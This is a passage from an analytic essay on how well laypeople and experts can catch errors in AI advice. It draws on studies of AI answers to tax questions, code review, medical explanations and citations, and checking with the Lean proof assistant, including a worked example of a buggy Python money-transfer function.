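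Consumers' questions can be difficult too. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test of 17 current models by Saturn, a British company that sells technology to financial advisers. On average, the models correctly answered 43% of money questions, but only 12% of those that combined several tax rules with precise figures. Saturn failed any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline, so many of the failed answers may have been partly useful. Over half of the failures were classed as incomplete answers or missing figures and deadlines, the kind of error laypeople find hardest to catch. Only 6% involved invented rules.

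### Taxpayers and professionals as checkers

No published experiment appears to have compared taxpayers with tax professionals at spotting wrong AI tax advice. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* comes closest, but it studies whether people follow AI tax advice. American taxpayers read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who wants to deduct meals eaten during video calls with clients. An AI chatbot or a certified public accountant (CPA) told Alex either that the meals were deductible or that they were not, while a control group saw no advice. Participants then predicted what Alex would do.

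The AI's advice influenced participants' predictions, though less than the accountant's did. Participants also expected Alex to rely more on advice that lowered the tax bill. Swider deliberately chose a question on which the law is unclear, so there was no error to catch. Still, the result suggests that taxpayers may be least critical of errors that could later lead to a penalty.

Professionals may have a similar bias. Swider cites earlier research in which they gave more weight to evidence supporting their client's preferred position. Some also trust chatbots on questions they cannot judge. In Accountants Daily's *Concerns grow as taxpayers turn to ChatGPT for tax information and advice*, the Australian tax adviser Ani Tuna says she has seen advisers rely on ChatGPT to decide whether a client qualifies for small-business tax concessions.

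### How long an error can stay hidden

A taxpayer who files a wrong return may not hear about the error for years. Bloomberg Government's *Taxpayer Not Entitled to Deductions, Accuracy-Related Penalty Upheld for Substantial Understatement* (2025) describes an October 2025 ruling on deductions from a 2020 return. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation* covers *Beacom v. Commissioner*, in which a couple claimed credits on their 2021 return that supposedly dated back more than two decades. The IRS rejected the credits and demanded $11,057 in tax plus a $2,211.40 penalty. An error copied from a chatbot could take just as long to surface, though neither case was about AI.

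Most errors may never be found, since Swider puts the average chance of an audit at less than 1%. Suppose a chatbot's mistake makes someone underpay by $1,000. If the chance of an audit is 1%, and an audit would make them pay the missing tax plus a 20% penalty, the expected cost is $12 plus interest. If the mistake makes them overpay by $1,000, they lose the full amount unless they notice it. Someone who cared only about money would therefore have much more reason to check for overpayments than for underpayments.

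Many taxpayers care about more than money, and a survey cited by Swider found that accuracy was their top priority when preparing a return. Risk also varies widely around the average. The IRS compares returns with reports from employers and banks, so it is more likely to notice unreported wages than a wrongly claimed deduction.

People also learn little from experience because of the delay. A taxpayer who has followed a chatbot's advice for three years without hearing from the IRS may conclude that the advice was right, although the IRS usually wouldn't have contacted them by then about a wrong return either.

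### Who pays the penalty

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, warns that taxpayers are ultimately responsible for what they report and should not rely on AI for complex tax questions. The accuracy penalty is 20% of the underpayment caused by negligence or disregard of the rules, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Penalizes ‘Pretty Sophisticated’ Taxpayer*.

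A taxpayer can avoid the penalty, though not the tax, by showing "reasonable cause" and good faith. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, this depends partly on the person's efforts to work out the right tax, and on their experience, education and sophistication. The law therefore expects more checking from people better able to do it, and a layperson who made an honest effort may be forgiven for an error that would cost an accountant a penalty.

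Relying on a human professional can also count as reasonable cause. Courts ask whether the adviser was competent and whether the taxpayer supplied all the necessary and accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) reports that the Tax Court accepted this defence in February 2026 from taxpayers who had followed an advisory firm's advice on research credits.

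Software has offered much less protection. *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017) reports a Tax Court ruling that a taxpayer could not blame tax software for errors that led to penalties. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) reports that the court held in *Bunney v. Commissioner* that TurboTax is only as good as the information entered. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot whose user left out an important fact.

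A taxpayer may also rely on an accountant who relied on AI. Gray Reed, a law firm, noted in 2025 that a court might have to decide in a future case whether this still counts as reasonable cause.

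## Code: running the program and reading it

Code is the easiest kind of AI advice for a layperson to test, because they can run it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a program to rename holiday photos can try it on copies of a few pictures and look at the names. If the program stops with an error or leaves the names unchanged, the user knows within seconds that something is wrong, without reading any code.

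Many people now make software by "vibe coding", which means describing what they want in ordinary language, running what the AI produces and asking for changes until it seems to work. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who do this, a third of whom had no programming training.

A failed run doesn't show the user what to change, though. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI.

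Running a program also helps only if the user can recognise a wrong result. A wrong sales forecast is harder to spot than a photo with the wrong name, because the number can look plausible. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience to find the flaws in eight data analyses by an AI. The code had run without errors, and the participants read a plain-English account of what it did and found. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus in addition to their $8 fee.

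The participants detected none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI was asked to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten noticed, though this takes no technical knowledge. The participants were also worse at spotting omissions than explicit mistakes. The AI was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be no easier to spot.

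### Ten lines that pass their tests

Suppose a club wants an app that lets members send each other money, and an AI writes this function in Python, a popular programming language:

```python
def transfer(balances, sender, receiver, amount):
    if sender not in balances:
        return "Unknown sender"
    if receiver not in balances:
        return "Unknown receiver"
    if balances[sender] < amount:
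        return "Not enough money"
    balances[sender] -= amount
    balances[receiver] += amount
    return "Done"
```

The function looks up both members, refuses the transfer if the sender has too little money, and otherwise moves the amount from one balance to the other. The obvious test is to give Ana £100 and Ben £50, then send £30 from Ana to Ben. Ana correctly ends up with £70 and Ben with £80. A more careful tester also tries an unknown sender, an unknown receiver and a transfer of £500, and gets the right refusal each time. Together, these four tests run every line of the function.

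Now Ana sends Ben −£30. Her £100 balance is not less than −£30, so the transfer goes ahead. Subtracting −£30 from Ana's balance raises it to £130, and adding −£30 to Ben's lowers it to £20. Ana has taken £30 from Ben, and the function returns "Done".

A programmer who has worked on payments would probably notice on a first reading that nothing in the function requires the amount to be positive. Adding that condition fixes the problem. A novice could just as easily test the function with minus £30, but has little reason to think of it, since nobody sends a negative amount in normal use.

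### What running a program misses

Each run tries only one set of inputs. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester picks n of them at random. The chance that every test passes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the program fails on 1% of inputs, ten tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. It takes about 300 tests to bring that down to 5%. A user who tries three or four examples has therefore ruled out only frequent failures.

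The formula underestimates security risks, because attackers don't pick inputs at random. The club's members could make thousands of ordinary transfers without a problem, and the first dishonest transfer could still empty everyone else's account.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who considered most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones included edge cases (unusual but possible inputs) that the AI had left out, requests it had misunderstood and assumptions it had not confirmed. A program can contain most of these faults and still run smoothly.

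A program can also do everything its user asked for and still be insecure. The transfer function never checks who is making the request. If the rest of the app accepts any sender's name without checking it, Ben can send Ana's money to himself, and every test of the balances will pass. Asking the AI to handle security does not reliably prevent such flaws. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that AI agents often recognised a security risk but did not write code that prevented it. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate of one type of flaw, which the paper calls "hidden security rules", from 24.2% to 6.1%, but raised the rate of another, "insecure instructions", from 8.3% to 25.0%.

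Other faults appear only when the code becomes part of a larger system. If Ana has £100 and makes two transfers of £80 at the same moment, both may pass the balance check before the app deducts either. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, gave some developers a program with a similar fault. It saved every upload in the same temporary place before renaming it, so people who uploaded at the same time could get each other's files. Somebody testing the program by themselves would never see this.

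Code may also have to follow the conventions of a field that the programmer doesn't know. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude reviewed several faulty functions five times each, without a description of what they should do. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the functions, depending on how much it could infer from the code itself. It never caught the fault in a function that estimated interest rates between known values without using the method customary in bond markets. In all five reviews, it raised a different concern and declared the function correct. A programmer who didn't know bond markets would have had the same difficulty, but a bond trader who couldn't program might have noticed that the interest rates looked wrong.

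Professional programmers usually write automated tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. These help only if they check the right thing. A test for the club's app might check that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. Ana's theft would pass this test, because the two members have £150 between them before it and £130 + £20 = £150 afterwards. The test would catch a bug that created or destroyed money, but not one that moved money to the wrong person.

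Many users let the AI write the tests as well as the program, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), tests written by AI often run and pass but are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people. A novice who sees a long list of passed tests can't easily tell whether any of them would have failed if the program had been wrong.

### Repairing a bug after a test has found it

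Even beginners can often repair AI-written code once a test shows them it is wrong. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described each task to an AI assistant, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the code. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system had the same model add a small bug, such as counting every negative number twice, and showed the student the faulty version. If the AI's code was already wrong, the student saw it unchanged.

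Students eventually solved the task in about 90% of the 2,636 sessions. The table shows how often a student's first response to faulty code succeeded.

| First response | Bug added on purpose | AI's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 92% | 63% |
| Asked the AI again | 88% | 43% |
| All responses | 90% | 51% |

These figures measure students' ability to fix bugs, not to notice them. Students could see which hidden tests the code had failed, and the course had warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes. In everyday use, nobody supplies hidden tests, and some of the bugs would be easy to overlook. In one, a counter had no starting value. In C, the language the students were using, such a program may give the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

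The table also does not show that the AI's own mistakes are generally harder to repair than planted ones. The system planted bugs only in code that already worked, so a small change usually fixed them, and the median edit was four characters. The AI's own mistakes often came from an unclear or incomplete request, and the median edit was 24 characters.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) compared novices with experienced programmers. The 25 volunteers had up to two hours to correct nine faulty programs; 10 could use GPT-4o mini and 15 had no AI. Every attempt went through a program prover, software that checks mathematically whether code meets a written specification. A proof covers all the inputs the specification allows, so a fix that worked only for a few examples would not pass.

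Overall, the people without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions, and nobody with AI solved the hardest task. But novices with AI did clearly better than novices without it, while among people with about five years' programming experience or more, those without AI did somewhat better.

The session recordings suggest one way AI can slow people down. Some participants fell into what the researchers call a hallucination loop, trying one plausible but wrong suggestion after another. Novices sent the AI an average of 25 requests, and experienced programmers sent about five. The researchers think the experienced programmers needed fewer because they could tell sooner which suggestions were useful.

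This is weak evidence about expertise. Dividing 25 people by both experience and access to AI leaves only a handful in each group, and all four volunteers who dropped out had been assigned to use AI. The pattern was also different for experience with Eiffel, the programming language of the tasks. People who knew Eiffel well seemed to benefit most from AI, which suggests that knowing the language matters in a different way from years of programming.

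Participants learned from the prover whether a bug remained, just as the students did from the hidden tests. Neither of these studies, nor the research organisation METR's trial of experienced developers, counted how many AI errors people overlooked. The METR trial measured how long the developers' work took.

### Noticing a bug without being told

An older study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir and colleagues, 2024), did count overlooked errors. The study gave an early version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and found wrong information in 52% of its answers. When 12 programmers read some of the answers, they overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time, so their hit rate was about 61%.

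Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the 52% is out of date. The 39% may not apply today either. Programmers have since had years of practice with AI, but the remaining mistakes may be subtler. Twelve people are also too few to show how the hit rate changes with experience.

The hit rate can be much lower for security flaws. Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professional developers work on a task of their choice with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had just interviewed the developers about security, but none mentioned it in their first instructions to the AI. Only two found security flaws that the task description had not pointed out. One saw immediately that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. This is the same flaw as in the club's app, where Ben can pose as Ana. The other asked the AI about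 further security concerns, and it named a type of attack he had not considered.

These two developers had two and three years' experience, and the other 12 had between one and five. Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who would do well. But with only two successes, the study was unlikely to reveal a pattern, and it included nobody with more than five years' experience. It does show that working as a programmer is not enough to make someone look for security flaws.

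Surveys of developers also suggest that professionals miss bugs. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 of 20 developers interviewed said that AI tends to produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code alone. Neither result measures what share of bugs developers catch, because a developer who caught 999 bugs and missed one would still count among the 99.1%.

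Careful reading seems to matter more than seniority. In Latif and colleagues' survey, developers who read AI-written code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. How well people understood the code depended on whether they had written it themselves or it followed their team's conventions, not on their seniority. A senior developer reading code in an unfamiliar style may therefore lose some of the advantage of experience.

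People who can't program know that AI-written code has faults, but they are less likely to check or fix it. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, people without programming training, novices and professionals had similar opinions of the code's quality. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only people without training said they never did. They were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code.

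Practice may explain these differences better than job titles do. After the researchers controlled for how much people used AI and how much they programmed without it, the three groups no longer differed significantly. People who programmed more without AI checked its code more often. The survey relied on self-reports and measured how often people checked, not how many errors they found.

Several recent experiments could have measured how well people detect faults but had other aims. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. The participants spent up to 60% longer looking at code labelled as AI-written but did not scan it more thoroughly. The researchers did not count the faults that participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

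*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied how labels affected engineers' opinions of code. In the study, 447 Microsoft engineers at four job levels reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. They rated identical code lower when a label said its author was junior, but a note that the author had used AI made no measurable difference. Some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one.

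The paper doesn't report how many of the planted bugs engineers at each level found, which would be the most useful evidence yet on how experience affects detection. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) also compared 79 students with 14 professionals by asking them to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four security flaws. Both repairs worked, so the study didn't test whether participants could catch errors.

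### More reported flaws than experts can handle

AI can now find security flaws faster than software maintainers can deal with them. *Vibe Coding* concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at telling which of its findings are real. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than 100 issues found with AI tools. He cautioned that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

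Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI shows the backlog. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total had been fixed, as far as the ledger showed.

Checking is only one possible reason for the gap. After confirming that a flaw is real, maintainers still have to write a repair, make sure it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Many maintainers are volunteers with little time, some reports may be recent, and the ledger may not include every repair. The two counts don't show how much each factor contributes.

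If each of the 4,866 reports took an hour to confirm, that step alone would still keep one person busy full time for about two and a half years. Sharing the work among more programmers would help less than it seems, because the expertise needed is often specific to one piece of software. A maintainer may know at once that another part of the program already blocks a reported attack, while an equally experienced outsider would first have to find and understand that part. False reports also take up time the maintainer could spend on real flaws.

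## Explanations, citations and machine-checked proofs as aids to checking

A software maintainer can confirm a reported flaw much faster if the report includes a short program that triggers it. Other AI advice can also include aids to checking, such as explanations, citations or formal proofs. Each aid makes only some steps of a check easier, and how much effort it saves a person depends on what they already know.

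### What an explanation is worth

Suppose the chatbot in the housing example had explained its answer by saying that section 21 requires the landlord to give two months' notice. A housing lawyer would know immediately that the answer relies on a repealed law. The tenant would notice nothing wrong, and might find the answer more convincing because it names a section. But a tenant who searched for section 21 would probably learn that it no longer applies.

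An explanation helps a reader judge an answer only if the reader finds faults more often in explanations for wrong answers than in those for right ones. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and a lawyer finds a fault in 80% of the explanations for wrong answers and 5% of those for right ones. When the lawyer finds no fault, the chance that the answer is wrong drops to 5%. If a layperson finds a fault in 10% of explanations whether the answer is right or wrong, finding no fault leaves that chance at 20%. The laypeople in the skin-diagnosis experiments were probably closer to the second case, since written explanations persuaded them of wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

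### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Experts can benefit more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment in which 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

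| Form of advice | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. They followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning.

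Part of the gain may also have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses and raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. The researchers point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. There were only 20 cases, and GPT-4 gave four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format and five in the diagnosis-only format, so the comparison of how radiologists handled errors depends on very few cases.

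The ranked list did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so a radiologist stops considering others. If so, a format that seems to make comparison easier can make an omission harder to notice.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

A citation saves the checker the work of finding a source. The checker then has to judge whether that source supports the claim, which is usually easier than judging whether the claim is true but still takes knowledge. For example, a passage may discuss the right disease and drug without establishing that the drug suits the patient in question.

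In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda and colleagues tested how well specialists answer that question. They built CORA, an AI system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

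Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first. It divides them by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
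| CORA wrong: physician kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Without apparent support, the physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice, failing to adopt it in 33 of 50 cases, so the 92% may not reflect skill at recognising bad advice. When a citation seemed to support CORA, they usually switched, whether or not they should have. Apparent support therefore seems to have made them more willing to change their minds in general, but not much better at deciding when to do so.

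Switching was still a reasonable policy, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in which a citation seemed to support it. The counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. But on the questions CORA got wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34% after they saw its advice. That fall matters to a hospital that wants its doctors to catch the AI's errors, but it isn't visible in the average accuracy, which rose.

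Three physicians each rated CORA's citations for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. By that standard, 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had no supporting citation, as did 25 of its 168 right answers. Rejecting every answer without a supporting citation would therefore catch 54% of the wrong answers but also reject 15% of the right ones. This is a useful test, but it would miss almost half of the errors even with three physicians checking the citations.

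The difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is large, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower rate runs from 17% to 53%. More importantly, the researchers did not randomly assign supporting citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for a different one. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations caused the gains or the losses.

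In one respect the test was easier than ordinary use, because the physicians had to assess every passage before they could change their answer, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. Someone using a chatbot may never open the source. Evidence on people without expertise is mixed. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised trust in AI answers even when the researchers chose them at random.

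### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The radiology study recommends explanations and the CORA study warns about citations, but their main results are similar, with average accuracy rising by about 12 percentage points in both. Neither shows that the added material helped experts resist wrong advice.

The worrying figure in the CORA study appears only because the researchers separated wrong answers that seemed well supported from those that did not. Spitzer and colleagues did not ask radiologists whether they found each explanation convincing. The radiologists might have followed most of the convincing wrong diagnoses and few of the others, which could still average out at 30%.

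The kind of material may also matter. Step-by-step reasoning about a scan includes claims, such as the location of a mass, that a radiologist can check against the image. A textbook passage describes a disease in general, so every sentence in it can be true even when CORA's conclusion about the patient is wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment has given the same experts both kinds of material for the same wrong answers.

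### Linking a claim to the data behind it

When an AI draws its claims from a dataset, software can show the exact steps behind each number. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for records of visits to a shopping website. A user who points at "31.3%" sees which visitors the AI selected, what it counted and how it calculated the figure. Ordinary chatbots offer only the program code, which many users can't read.

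The researchers tested the idea in two online experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did some data analysis at work. One group saw claims with no explanation, another saw them with code and its output, and a third saw them with the linked steps, which the researchers call citations. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the first experiment all ten claims were right, and in the second four were wrong.

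| | No explanation | Code | Linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, right claims | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Experiment 2, right claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Experiment 2, wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People given no explanation rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the right ones. With linked steps, the ratings of right and wrong claims differed by almost five points on a scale that spans six points.

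However, the system had already marked the errors in red for the group with linked steps. Participants may have understood the mistake from reading the steps, or simply believed the marking. The experiment can't separate the two, and it didn't test what happens when the system misses an error. In the first experiment, people gave unmarked claims with linked steps an average of 2.55, so they might well accept a wrong claim that the system had failed to mark. Somebody still has to judge how reliable the marking is, as with the AI critics that researchers have proposed for human oversight.

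The group with code had no such markings, so its results better show what people can find themselves. They rated wrong claims 2.4 points lower than right ones, although 16 of the 30 had no coding experience or described themselves as beginners. Finding some errors took little more than comparing two numbers, as when the output gave a ratio of 1,844 but the claim was "over 2,000". Other errors were omissions. In one, the AI reported a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70 but had not selected that age group. Without a red marking, a reader can find this error only by noticing that a step is missing.

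Law and colleagues measured ratings rather than decisions. Linked steps mostly help with finding evidence and judging the answer. They help less with correcting errors, because a manager who doubts a number may still not know how to fix it.

### Letting a program check the proof

Mathematicians can hand much more of the checking to a computer. They write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, in steps small enough for the computer to confirm that each one follows from those before it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on AI and mathematics, describes the aim as removing "expertise and persuasion" from checking.

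Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts or rejects every proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had at least one such bug. But Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in the talk *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it independently.

A formal proof can greatly reduce the work of checking. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). His argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, which very few people could have checked. According to Quanta Magazine, it had a formal proof by 10 November 2026. Instead of following the 500 pages, a reader now only has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as Helfgott's claim about odd numbers. Anyone who knows what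 a prime is and has learned to read a little Lean could probably do that.

Formal proofs used to take too long to write for most research, and writing them required separate expertise. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the resulting "trust bottleneck", in which no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Anthropic's AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

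On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. According to the mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. Proof checkers such as Lean are very good at catching sign errors, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the step before it.

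The three withdrawals don't show how many other errors the manuscripts without Lean code contain. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues". A reader still needs a specialist to check the arguments in these manuscripts.

### Judging what the program has proved

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. Lean's manual makes this a condition of trusting the check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" even if it means something else.

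Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. The theorem is that, for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but refers to "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the false statement, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only exponents divisible by four, a case that follows from Fermat's own work in the 17th century, Lean would accept a proof of it, but that proof would not establish the full theorem.

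Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper "has Lean code" could easily think that a computer had checked the main result.

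According to Xena, this comparison is usually easy for a Lean expert, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took tens of thousands of pages. Understanding the formal statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

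Running the check can also take more than an ordinary computer. Anthropic's agents produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long. Xena describes an attempt to check it on a personal machine, which ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Why most medical and legal advice has no proof to check

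A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its starting points. Mathematicians agree on their starting points, but a doctor starts from symptoms, test results and studies of other patients, which make a diagnosis more or less likely without guaranteeing it. A proof checker could confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a formula, but not that the weight is accurate or that the drug is a good choice.

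Law looks more promising because some of its rules are precise. A programmer could write England's notice periods in a formal language, and software could prove the earliest date a given notice can expire. But someone would still have to enter the right facts, including any that the tenant in the housing example did not know to mention. Other rules depend on phrases such as "reasonable notice", which a court may have to interpret in each case.

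The formal version of the law can also be wrong. In OpenAI's tax demonstration, GPT-4 reasoned correctly from an incomplete copy of the law and got a wrong figure, so a proof checker working from the same text would have accepted the figure.

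## Giving AI advice to people who cannot check it

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health, tax or tenancy have no training in the subject, and no proof checker can confirm the answer for them. Their safety depends on how often the answers are wrong, what they do with them, and who bears the harm when they are wrong.

### What people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

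A quarter of the 890 said they compare the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. Another 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues note that the second habit misses errors that look normal, such as the "two months" in the housing example. Among those who don't check, some trust the AI, some use it only for unimportant things, and some are in a hurry. One respondent wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

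These are people's own accounts, and many people would rather describe themselves as careful. An experiment that recorded behaviour gives a less comfortable picture.

### What people did when researchers watched

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

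Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check, but participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either. One reason is that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answer to each question from search results, picking the most common misleading one. For example, when asked which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot answered French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country. Someone who searched could easily find pages that seemed to confirm it. This made the test harder than looking up an invented savings product, but similar to the tenant's situation when they open a government page and read "usually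 at least 2 months".

People who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not clearly more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they found. People who consulted other AI tools were also more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools. The kind of people who consult other AI tools may therefore be more accurate even without them.

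### Learning which adviser to distrust

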